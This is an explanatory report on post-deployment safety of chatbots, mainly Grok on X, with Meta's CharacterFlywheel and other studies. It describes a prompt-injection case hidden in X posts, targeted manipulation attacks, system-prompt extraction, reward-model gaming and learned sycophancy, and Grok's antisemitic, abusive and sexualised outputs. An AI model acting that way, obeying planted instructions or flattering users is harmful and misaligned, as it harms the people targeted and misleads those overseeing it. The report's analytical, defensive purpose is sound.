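With a mixture of 20% junk and 80% comparison posts, the scores for reasoning and safety were within a point of those for the comparison set alone. At 50% junk, the risk score reached 89, though the score on science questions fell by less than three points. This suggests that a developer could limit the share of short, popular posts instead of banning them, but the figures come from one model, and the right limit for another could be quite different.

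A filter that checks posts one at a time is unlikely to reject a short joke with 600 likes. The first sort ignored content, so some of the posts may have been abusive, but removing only the abusive posts would still have left a training set full of very short ones.

The researchers then tried to repair the model that had trained on short, popular posts. They increased the instruction training from 5,000 examples to 50,000, nearly five times as much text as the junk. In separate runs they added up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text, which helped less. Even the best repaired models performed worse than the original model. The gap narrowed from about 20 points to 17.3 on the science questions, from about 23 to 9 on long texts, and from about 27 to 17.4 on safety.

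Criticism from another model worked better than self-criticism. The damaged model made more errors after reviewing its own answers, but after six rounds of review by GPT-4o mini, it was again working through problems about as often as the original model. A company should probably not check a model's output with a copy that has the same fault.

This pilot study trained small models on a high concentration of social media posts, whereas commercial models learn from posts mixed with a great deal of other text. It also compared extremes, since few posts are both long and entirely ignored. The exact losses would not carry over to a system like Grok, but the result is still a good reason to test reasoning and refusals after each round of training on posts, even when every post has passed a filter.

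### Release checks at Meta and elsewhere

Few companies describe how they check a chatbot that they retrain on users' conversations, but Meta has. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's social chatbots, which play characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by April 2025.

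Meta filters the conversations for safety and privacy before training on them. No character can supply more than 3% of the sample, so a few popular ones can't dominate it. Each new model must then pass automated safety tests and a review by *red-teamers*, people who try to provoke it into bad behaviour. Meta also compares its replies with those of the previous version, using conversations kept out of training. Finally, Meta runs a seven-day A/B test, usually giving the new model to 10% of users.

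Meta uses a reward model to predict which of two replies people will prefer, but version 12 of its chatbot showed that higher scores from this model don't always mean people like the chatbot more. On conversations with the public, the model scored version 12's reply above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65%. On internal conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, people who used version 12 engaged with the chatbot 2.9% less than before.

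Meta now treats a very high score, or a large gap between the two scores, as a warning. It aims for a win rate of about 60% and tries to stay below 65%. The next three versions kept to these limits, and engagement rose again.

Nie and colleagues also advise against rewarding a model directly for predicted thumbs-up clicks. They found that users often click at the end of a conversation, when people are exchanging thanks and good nights, so the model would learn to flatter. They cite ChatGPT's sycophancy as an example of the same problem. Meta therefore uses predicted clicks only to help choose replies for the training data.

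One of their experiments shows that drift can occur without a reward for it. The researchers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so an emoji could not earn a higher score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the training conversations contained emojis and the model copied the style of the earlier messages. Meta now cleans these conversations as well as correcting the reward model. The model could presumably pick up a more harmful habit, such as agreeing with the user, in the same way.

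Meta's checks probably would not catch that. The company tracks false refusals, formatting, preachiness and other aspects of style across versions, but none of the measures it lists tests whether the model agrees with a user who is wrong. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, and some of it may well be, particularly since preachy replies became rarer. But a model becoming sycophantic would produce the same rise, and could also do well in an A/B test that measures engagement.

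*SAGE* (2026) describes a check for this problem in a mental health chatbot. Its developers test different prompts in repeated rounds, without retraining the model, and promote the version that brings more users back the next day. An automated system also checks each version's messages for sycophancy and safety violations, and a version that gets worse on either can't be promoted, even if it brings more users back.

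In one round, the developers rejected a version designed to give briefer replies because it showed about five times as much sycophancy as the version running alongside it, though its results for returning users were acceptable. Over eight rounds, the promoted versions were sycophantic in roughly 1.6–2.7% of messages. These figures depend on the accuracy of the automated system, but error probably doesn't explain a fivefold difference between two versions judged in the same way. Few people would have expected a request for shorter replies to increase sycophancy, which is a good reason to run the check on every change.

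Counting bad messages can still miss harm that builds up over a conversation. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) gives the example of a companion chatbot whose sympathy reinforces a user's wish to restrict their eating, though each reply may sound kind on its own. The study simulates users with different personalities, has them hold whole conversations with the chatbot, and uses a classifier to look for harm.

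It also suggests using the classifier during training, to penalise replies that it predicts will be harmful. Meta's twelfth version is a reason for caution, because a model can learn to score well without giving better replies. A developer who trains against one classifier should use a different one, or human reviewers, to decide whether the model is fit for release.

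## Grok's text replies on X, 2025–2026

OpenAI's sycophantic update changed ChatGPT's weights. xAI blamed three faults in Grok's 2025 replies on the instructions the model reads or the code that assembles them, both of which are easier to alter than weights. A change to either requires no training and affects the next reply to every user. The operator can reverse it just as quickly once somebody notices it.

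xAI took over X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, according to Social Media Today. The AI subsidiary now goes by SpaceX Super Intelligence, the name that Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, uses in reporting two lawsuits over Grok's image editing.

### How posts reach Grok

On its help page, X documents two of the ways posts reach Grok, training on public posts and live search. xAI confirmed a third, the thread Grok is replying to, in its explanation of the July 2025 fault, which said the bot had followed earlier posts in the thread too closely. Neither company explains how it ranks or screens posts before Grok reads them.

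X may also share a user's profile, posts and interests with xAI to personalise Grok's answers, unless the user opts out. If this applies to public replies as well as private chats, two people could get different answers to the same question, which would make a reported fault harder to reproduce.

Going by SpaceX's 2026 filing for a share offering, Grok seems to be retrained in batches rather than continuously on posts from X. SpaceX describes Grok 5 there as a separate model still in training. It also calls X a "data engine" for its AI business and describes Grok's "direct, real-time access" to what people write on X, about 350 million posts a day, but retrieval alone would provide that access.

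Statements about feedback also leave it unclear whether Grok performs live updates. In July 2025 xAI said that X's millions of users helped it to "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved". This could mean only that staff read complaints and prepare a new version, such as Grok 4.20 Beta 2, which LatestLY described in March 2026. Frequent releases would not establish live updates either, because a company can still check each version before releasing it.

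Posts can contain instructions as well as opinions. In February 2025 Fabian Stelzer, an X user, posted a made-up word and a request for a haiku praising an AI product. Willison reported that when someone then used the word in a question to Grok 3, it replied with the haiku. This is *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read. Stelzer had written part of the post in decorative characters, which a simple word list would not match. Willison called X one of the most hostile environments he could imagine for this kind of attack.

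xAI had already received a warning. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported several ways to manipulate Grok, including attacks that affected only users with a certain name or location. These worked because the system prompt began with the user's details. Rehberger answered many questions about the attacks over several weeks, but xAI closed every report as "Informational".

### Why a public reply is different

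In a private chat, the user and the bot write nearly everything the model reads. When someone tags Grok in a public thread, the model may also read posts by strangers, who can see its answer. The person tagging Grok may want it to settle an argument with one of them.

In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues studied 41,735 public exchanges with Grok between August and November 2025. Users asked for information in about half of them and asked Grok to check a fact in 21.7%. Fact-checking was more common deep in threads, and requests for opinions or creative writing tended to come at the start. Grok sometimes acted as a judge between users and sometimes as one user's opponent, roles the researchers contrast with its use in private conversations.

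The researchers also counted more than 7.1 million posts requesting a reply from Grok in the last week of August, and found that Grok answered about 62% of requests over the whole period. If that rate held that week, Grok posted roughly 26,000 public replies an hour, more than four times Tay's average. Reading all of them before they appeared would require a very large staff.

Half of the replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. Most bad replies therefore reach very few people, while a few spread widely. Staff who review the most viewed replies first will find the most damaging ones sooner, but they won't learn how often Grok gives bad replies.

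Another difficulty for outsiders measuring this is that replies disappear. Mei and colleagues could retrieve only 85% of the replies two days later. Their spot checks suggested that when a reply was missing, the user's post that prompted it was usually gone too. A count of bad replies made a week after a scandal will probably be too low.

### Unapproved prompt changes, February and May 2025

In February 2025, X users discovered that Grok had an instruction to ignore "all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They learned this from Grok's own responses, according to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*. The instruction affected retrieval by directing the model to disregard certain search results.

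A filter on Grok's replies would have missed this fault, because a reply that leaves out a source contains nothing offensive. Users found it because Grok would repeat its instructions when asked. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without approval. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reproduces a since-deleted post, apparently about the same episode, in which Babuschkin wrote that the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin also said xAI deliberately let users see its prompts.

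After the second change took effect at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists affected questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. Users again noticed the fault first, and CNBC reproduced it.

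By the next day Grok seemed normal and refused to discuss the subject. As far as press reports show, xAI said when the change was made but not when it was removed, so outsiders can only estimate that containment took about a day or less. Refusing was a reasonable stopgap, but it also kept honest users from discussing the subject, as Zo's refusals did with religion.

Like BlenderBot 3's false claims about the 2020 election, these replies could easily have passed a filter trained to detect abuse. Counting the replies that mentioned South Africa should have worked much better. Grok was bringing up the country in response to unrelated questions, such as one about baseball salaries, so the count would have jumped soon after 3:15 am. An alert that compared each hour's count with the same hour a week earlier might have alerted an engineer before most Americans were awake.

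xAI said that somebody had got around its review process to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. It named nobody and didn't publish the wording. Grok told users that its prompt required it to accept the "white genocide" story as real, even when a question was unrelated. That fits the replies, but a language model can invent an account of its instructions, so it is weak evidence of the exact words.

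When somebody later asked how many Jews Hitler had killed, Grok expressed doubt about the accepted figure of 6 million. xAI attributed this to the same change. For that to be true, some part of the change must still have been in effect or must have covered more than South Africa.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks to prevent employees from altering the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

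### Sixteen hours in July

The next major fault came less than eight weeks later. On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". At about 11 pm Pacific time on the following Monday, the company updated code that prepares the model's input. According to the apology that Engadget reproduced, this update brought back instructions that xAI had stopped using.

On Tuesday Grok commented on a screenshot of a person it misidentified as "Cindy Steinberg". It claimed she was celebrating the deaths of white children in floods in Texas, and hinted that her Jewish-sounding surname explained it. A user then asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. CBS News reported that users thought Grok was drawing on posts from far-right trolls. When users pointed out the mistake, Grok admitted it several times but kept making antisemitic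 comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

xAI said that it noticed the bad replies on Tuesday morning and that the update had been live for 16 hours when it disabled the bot. That puts the shutdown at about 3 pm in California. Even if staff had noticed only just before noon, Grok would have gone on posting for another three hours. If they noticed at 8 am, detection took nine hours and the remaining delay was seven.

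At the rate Mei and colleagues observed in late August, Grok would post about 420,000 replies in 16 hours. The 16-hour total in July was probably lower, because xAI didn't open the feature to all users until early August. Nobody has published the share of those replies that was antisemitic.

Shutting down the bot did not remove its existing posts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), published at 6:08 pm Pacific time, about three hours after the shutdown, reported that xAI was still deleting them. The company also said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

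xAI looked for the cause by running *ablations*, which remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault disappears. It identified three instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging.

These instructions could do harm in a hateful thread, even if each might seem harmless in one about football. If Wren had them and replied to six posts that used "kettle" as a slur, matching the tone would mean using the slur too. The next person to tag Wren would then give it seven such posts to match, including its own. xAI described much the same effect when it said the instructions reinforced any hate speech already in a thread.

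xAI could have paused the bot or rolled back to Monday's code before it knew which lines were responsible. The company did not say in its account whether it ran the ablations before or after the shutdown. If engineers spent Tuesday morning comparing sentences while Grok continued to post, they should have paused the bot or rolled back the code first.

After the shutdown, xAI removed the old code, restructured the surrounding system and published a new prompt. The full explanation came late on Friday, three days after the posts.

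### The prompt or the model?

xAI's explanation places the fault in the code and instructions around the language model. Musk gave a different emphasis on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. The two accounts can both be true, because an instruction to match a user's tone would make almost any model more compliant. Musk's version doesn't cover everything, however. Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references appeared without anyone prompting them.

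Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a prompt. He argued that a small change in instructions cannot push other companies' models into Nazism. According to Willison's entry, even if the prompt did trigger the behaviour, that would suggest xAI takes a much looser approach to safety than its competitors.

Bicking overstates his case slightly, since people do find ways to make other models say terrible things, but he is right in his main point that a prompt can trigger a fault the model's training should have prevented. xAI's ablations, if they worked as described, are evidence about what triggered the antisemitic replies, but they don't measure how readily Grok's weights produced them once the trigger was there.

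A fair test would be to give the same instructions and threads to several companies' models. If they all praised Hitler, Bicking would be wrong, but if only Grok did, removing the instructions would have left the underlying weakness in place. Outsiders could run this test only roughly, because xAI quoted only three lines of the old prompt.

There is also a little evidence about Grok's training. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* cites internal documents, reviewed by Business Insider, with instructions for the people labelling training examples to mark "woke ideology" and to avoid "social phobias" such as racism and antisemitism. This description does not make clear whether the labellers had to avoid bigoted text or avoid raising bigotry as a subject. If they had to avoid the subject, Grok could plausibly have become less likely to object to hateful posts, but establishing that would require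 comparing models trained with and without the guidance.

### How the May promises held up

The public record of Grok's prompts was incomplete in its first important test. Willison found that the instruction about offending politically correct people had never appeared in it. Before xAI published its explanation, he had searched the public prompts for a likely cause and picked two different lines, one of which allowed "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could substantiate them. His guess was sensible given the available evidence, but xAI blamed other text, which shows that an incomplete record can mislead even a careful reader.

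Willison criticised xAI for updating its record of prompts by hand and suggested publishing every new prompt automatically. That would help only if the system copied the complete text the model receives. The July instructions were added through code, so an accurate copy of the official prompt could still have omitted them.

The same gap may explain why the promised review did not prevent the fault. xAI did not call the July update unauthorised, which suggests that somebody had permission to make it. A reviewer reading the code change might well miss that it would restore three old sentences. Reviewers would have been more likely to catch this if the software had shown them the full instructions before and after the update, then run both versions on a few hundred real threads.

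The monitoring team is harder to judge. xAI didn't mention it in the July statements that the press quoted, and credited X's users with helping to find faults. If the team was on duty that night, it missed the problem until at least the early hours, and the bot then stayed online for several more hours. If the team did not yet exist, xAI had left its promise unfulfilled for eight weeks. Neither possibility is reassuring, although most of the posts may have come during the day, after users had noticed the problem and were provoking more of them.

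xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a controversial subject. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that users were describing odd answers to such questions on launch day. Simon Willison saw it search once for Musk's posts on Israel and Gaza.

xAI explained on 15 July that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and then looked for its maker's. The company added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Anyone could read the new wording on GitHub, and Willison linked to the exact change. Here outsiders could compare the fault, the explanation and the repair within a week of the launch.

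xAI announced its repair to Grok's surname search on the same day. The meme behind that fault was one in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", a name from the posts of 8 July. Deleting those posts had not been enough, because people had gone on talking about them, and the search picked up the discussion. xAI told the model to distrust outside sources about its identity and avoid searching for them. This was quick to do, but a model doesn't follow every instruction every time. Blocking such searches in code would have been more reliable, if the software could recognise the questions.

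Asking Grok for its prompt is not a reliable substitute for a public record. In July 2025 one user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to reveal its instructions. Willison later thought the refusal might have been a display bug, and that a prompt another user extracted could have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4's instructions.

In October 2025, xAI's GitHub page still listed a public collection of prompts for its chat assistant and its bot on X. But in April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publish the prompts for its chat systems. He may have thought xAI's collection was out of date, or he may not have considered xAI a major company. Either way, an old prompt on GitHub is weak evidence of the prompt Grok uses now.

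### Vulgar replies on request, March 2026

In early March 2026, X users began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments and telling it not to hold back. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) described a Sky News analysis that found racist, profane replies about Islam and Hinduism. Grok also falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, which killed 97 of them, and produced abuse about other football disasters when rival fans asked for it.

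Users got these replies by openly asking for them, without having to find a weakness in the code. The replies weaken the argument that old instructions were the whole problem in July, because xAI had removed those instructions eight months before the replies appeared. They don't settle the question, since Grok's current prompt may have encouraged vulgarity, and insulting people on request is different from praising Hitler unasked.

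The new Grok 4.20 version may have contributed. LatestLY reported that it followed complex instructions more accurately, which may have made it more likely to comply with requests to abuse a religion. The timing is suggestive at most, because Harris did not identify the version behind the replies, and people could have started making these requests because other users' results had amused them.

The posts also tested the hate-speech check that xAI had announced in July 2025. Such a check should stop profane attacks on Muslims or Hindus, but some reached the public, so the check had missed them or xAI had weakened or removed it. A few misses wouldn't show that the check was useless, because it may have blocked many other replies that journalists couldn't see. But these attacks were obvious, and the trend lasted several days, which should have given staff time to adjust the check.

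The football posts are harder for a filter to catch. Mocking the victims of a stadium disaster need not involve race or religion, so a classifier trained only on hate speech might pass it. When angry users objected to the Hillsborough reply, Grok defended it by saying that football fans are not a protected group under UK hate-speech law. But prosecutors have pursued fans for chants about the disaster. An operator has to decide whether to stop only illegal hatred or abuse more generally, and then train the filter for that.

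Many of the complaints to X came from journalists and football clubs. X deleted the posts that Sky News flagged. Liverpool was trying to get one post removed, and Manchester United had reported others. Elliott's *Elon Musk’s Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend* also found that many of the posts were gone but that X had announced no new protections. None of these news reports mentions X pausing the bot, and without a start time outsiders can't calculate how long containment took.

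Harris noticed that some requests for vulgar comments received no reply and thought this might mean that xAI had blocked certain words. That is possible, but Mei and colleagues found that Grok leaves more than a third of ordinary requests unanswered. Detecting a block would require sending many matched requests, with and without the suspected word, and comparing the response rates. Users could easily avoid a block on "vulgar" by asking for something "filthy", and the block would also stop harmless questions about Vulgar Latin.

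Harris said in a video that X's safety teams were urgently looking into Grok's role. Neither X nor xAI responded to Reuters' request for comment, and the agency could not immediately verify the video (*X investigating "racist and offensive" posts generated by Grok AI chatbot*, 2026). The following day, Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs, told a committee of British MPs that there had been "some unacceptable responses". He said that X had acted on the posts and that engineers were working to prevent a repeat (Carroll, 2026, *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*). He gave no cause in the remarks Carroll quotes, which were much less informative than xAI's explanation the previous July.

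### Reports from late 2026

In October 2026 Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, said it remained concerned about illegal hate and terrorist content on X. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reported that, by X's own figures, the company had met agreed targets for reviewing reports of suspect posts more quickly. Those targets cover the whole platform and apply only once someone reports a post, so they would not show whether xAI was finding Grok's faults sooner by itself.

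Later that month, Unger (2026), in *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies*, accused Grok of promoting fabricated allegations against Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio, days before the election. Unger reports that NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, had found Russian deepfakes attacking Brown on X. Retrieval could spread such claims, because Grok would find many posts telling the same story if many accounts repeated it. But Unger openly opposes Musk, and his newsletter is too weak a source to establish how often Grok repeated the claims or whether it presented them as true.

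*Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reported a very different reply in November, in which Grok publicly criticised its owner over the company he kept on X. Some of Musk's supporters might call that a fault, and a monitoring team that worked for him could face pressure to correct it. The reply suggests that Grok could still criticise Musk in public 21 months after an employee told it to ignore sources that accused him of spreading misinformation.

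## Grok's image editing on X and the regulators' response, 2025–2026

In the last days of 2025, X gave its users a feature for editing photos with Grok, and many used it to undress people in photos without their consent. The problem was what the feature allowed, not something trolls had taught Grok, so cleaning the training data or discarding dishonest ratings would not have fixed it. X and xAI had to restrict or withdraw the feature. They restricted it in stages and had added further limits by October 2026.

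### A warning, a paywall and a block

Grok's image-editing feature launched on 29 December, according to The Independent, and users needed only a photograph and a short request. Requests to put women in bikinis began quietly and became more explicit as they spread. By the end of the first week of January, users were making as many as 6,000 of these requests an hour, according to a Guardian analysis quoted in The Week's *Why X faces UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* (2026).

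Before the company said anything about the problem, an X user called Xyless discovered that Grok would also produce sexualised images of children, according to The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children*. By 3 January a statement on X had admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix. The Decoder attributes the statement to xAI, but Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, attributes it to a post by Grok. A chatbot can apologise for almost anything a user accuses it of, so a post by Grok would not show that any employee knew of the fault. If the statement came from xAI, the company had detected the fault within five days of the launch.

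X also warned users through a spokesperson that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content" (TechSpot, 2026). Those consequences included permanent suspension. The warning may have deterred some people, but Grok would still carry out such requests, and the images would be public before X could punish anyone. The warning also applied only to illegal content, and many of the images may have been legal to make where the user lived.

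On 9 January, X imposed its first restriction, limiting the editing feature to paying subscribers. Futurism (2026) points out that subscribers could still use it to undress people, and cites a Wired report that the web version of Grok continued to produce even more graphic images for free. The British prime minister's office said that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". The criticism was fair, although paying users are easier to identify and may therefore be more cautious.

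On 14 January X announced restrictions on Grok's image tools. Storey, in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*, quotes the company as saying that "technological measures" now stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users, including subscribers. X also said it would *geoblock* the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear, refusing requests from users in countries where such images are illegal.

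Storey notes that users might get around the country block with a VPN, a service that hides their location. The block also depends on where the user is, not where the person in the picture lives. A woman in Britain would have to rely on the worldwide block on editing if the request came from a country without such a law.

Eight days after that block, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* said that the standalone Grok app, which is separate from X, reportedly still undressed real people. Ofcom says that xAI (which it now calls SpaceXAI) also stopped the standalone service from generating or showing real people in revealing attire, but gives the date only as around the time it opened its investigation. Both accounts can be right if xAI made the change in late January or if the change missed some requests.

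Reuters, too, found that Grok continued to produce sexualised images on request, even when users said that the people shown had not consented. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026), which relays this finding, does not give the date of the tests or the number of requests that succeeded. The safeguards therefore sometimes failed, but outsiders can't tell how often. X could show this by publishing the results of regular tests, or by letting researchers sample Grok's images before and after each change.

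According to Ofcom, the company later also stopped people with UK internet addresses from generating pornography with standalone Grok's image generator, and from viewing or sharing the results. It stopped its companion chatbots, which play characters, from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users too.

Containment on X took 16 days, measured from the launch to the block on editing, compared with 16 hours for Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025. The 16-day figure is a minimum because it assumes the block worked. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If so, the company may have lacked the staff to build and test a reliable block quickly.

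It could still have withdrawn the feature on 3 January and brought it back once the block was ready. People who wanted to change the background of a holiday photo would have had to wait, a minor inconvenience when the feature was less than a week old. Withdrawal would have removed the easiest way to turn a stranger's photograph into a public sexual image. It would not have ended every problem, because xAI had released a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content the previous August.

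### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The count ran from the launch to 8 January according to Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* (2026), or to 9 January according to Engadget. If the statement of 3 January came from xAI and Grok posted the images at a steady rate, roughly half of them appeared after the company acknowledged the fault.

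According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly, and used AI software to help classify them. It found 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 probably showed children, according to figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH then multiplied its sample counts by about 231 to estimate the totals for all 4.6 million images.

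With a random sample of this size, the usual margin of error on the total of 3 million is about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on far fewer images, and the same calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

These ranges account only for sampling error, and classification errors could matter more. If the software wrongly classified one image in 400 as showing children and nobody corrected it, about 50 of the 101 would be errors. The software could also have missed some images of children. Telling a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a picture is hard for people as well as software.

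In a separate estimate that it called conservative, The New York Times (2026) found that at least 41% of Grok's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. This largely agrees with CCDH's estimate for 11 days, in which almost 2 million images showed women, according to The Independent. CCDH's overall figure of 65% is higher, but it also includes images of men and children.

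*Grok unleashed*, a study by Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics, used 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). Google's Gemini model classified 2% as showing someone aged 18 or under. This is higher than CCDH's rate of about 0.5% for children, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because Bouchaud's category included 18-year-olds and the studies classified images differently.

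In all three estimates, sexualised images were a large part of Grok's output. The estimates don't establish how many of these images were illegal or how many showed people who had not consented, since some users may have altered pictures of themselves or asked for people who don't exist. But CCDH counted only images that Grok posted publicly on X, so its total leaves out any that people made in the standalone app and kept or shared elsewhere.

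### What the law requires, and when

The main duty under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies before release. Very large platforms such as X must assess the risks of their services and take steps to reduce them, and must send the European Commission a separate risk report before launching a function that would have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

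A tester could have done a quick, basic assessment of the editing feature by uploading a photograph of a colleague, with permission, and asking Grok to undress them. X's risk reports provide little sign that the company considered the danger. Vergnolle examined X's three annual reports under the DSA and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

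Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in its risk assessment because Grok is either part of X or a related system. The Commission has yet to rule on this. If a platform can leave out a chatbot that posts on it millions of times a week, the duty to assess risks before release has little force.

The UK's Online Safety Act applies both before and after release. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) explains that a platform must update its risk assessment before making a significant change. It must also take proportionate steps to prevent people from encountering the most serious illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. If such content appears anyway, the platform needs systems that minimize how long it stays up, and it must remove the content "swiftly" once it knows about it, though the duty does not set a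 number of hours.

Some other countries set deadlines for removing intimate images. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request from the person shown. But platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal procedure, so the deadline did not yet bind X during the January surge. Australia's online safety regulator can order a platform to remove an intimate image within 24 hours.

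Such deadlines help a person who has found an image of herself, but they do little to limit the harm from a faulty feature. Each deadline starts with a complaint or an order about a particular image, so a platform could meet every one and still keep the feature online. Engadget puts Grok's output at about 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, it would have posted almost 550,000 more in the 48 hours allowed for removing the first.

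A new EU ban covers AI systems that produce sexually explicit or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, often called "nudification" tools, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The EU added the ban to its AI Act after the outcry over Grok, and it began to apply on 2 December 2026. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

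The ban prohibits offering a system made for this purpose and using one in this way. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), it also prohibits offering a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. The safety requirement matters most for a general tool like Grok, whose developer can say that it has many other uses. A company that releases an editing feature two weeks before adding safeguards would now risk a fine from the day of release.

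It is less clear how much of what Grok posted in January the ban would cover. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), the rules concern intimate body parts and sexually explicit acts, so they may not cover a picture of someone in an ordinary bikini. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

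### The EU and UK cases in December 2026

The Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026, and on 3 December Vergnolle described its outcome as still open. The Commission had already fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025, before the fault became public. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* lists only one other DSA fine so far, against the shopping site Temu.

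Ofcom acted quickly at first, contacting X on 5 January, giving the company four days to explain itself and opening a formal investigation on 12 January. In early December the investigation was still open, and Ofcom had not announced a provisional finding against X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) sets out the next steps. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it must send the company a provisional notice and consider its reply before making a final decision. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

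On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including how it handles reports and complaints. The investigation had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without an age check, and X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom said this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It made no finding on whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content, and said it might return to those duties.

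The case does not cover image generation in the standalone Grok service, which Ofcom said it could not investigate because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. The changes to that service therefore came from talks with the company, without a ruling that the law required them.

In May, X promised to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. It had met these targets by October. *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports Ofcom's confirmation that these promises were not part of the Grok case. Ofcom's remaining concern was how effectively X removes illegal posts after people report them. X's review times are not evidence about Grok's images or how quickly X dealt with them.

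X says it removes illegal content, suspends those responsible and has restricted the feature for everyone. Musk said that the UK government "wants any excuse for censorship". His objection is weaker here than it would be in a dispute over political opinions, because the Grok case concerns intimate images of people who did not consent and sexual images of children.

Critics think the regulators have been too slow. Liz Kendall, the UK's technology secretary, said in January that the public and the victims would "not accept any delay", Roch Valley Radio reported. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson, wanted Ofcom to block X immediately while it investigated. Ofcom can't do that without asking a court, which may order internet providers to block a site, including on an interim basis, in the most serious cases of continuing failure.

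Ofcom defends its pace by saying that its findings must be fair and able to survive a legal challenge. That is a good reason to hear X's side before imposing a fine, but a weaker reason to go 11 months without a provisional view. Pressure from regulators may have worked faster than their formal powers. X introduced the paywall on the day of Ofcom's deadline and announced the wider block two days after the investigation opened. The timing doesn't prove that Ofcom caused either change, because X also faced public anger, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok.

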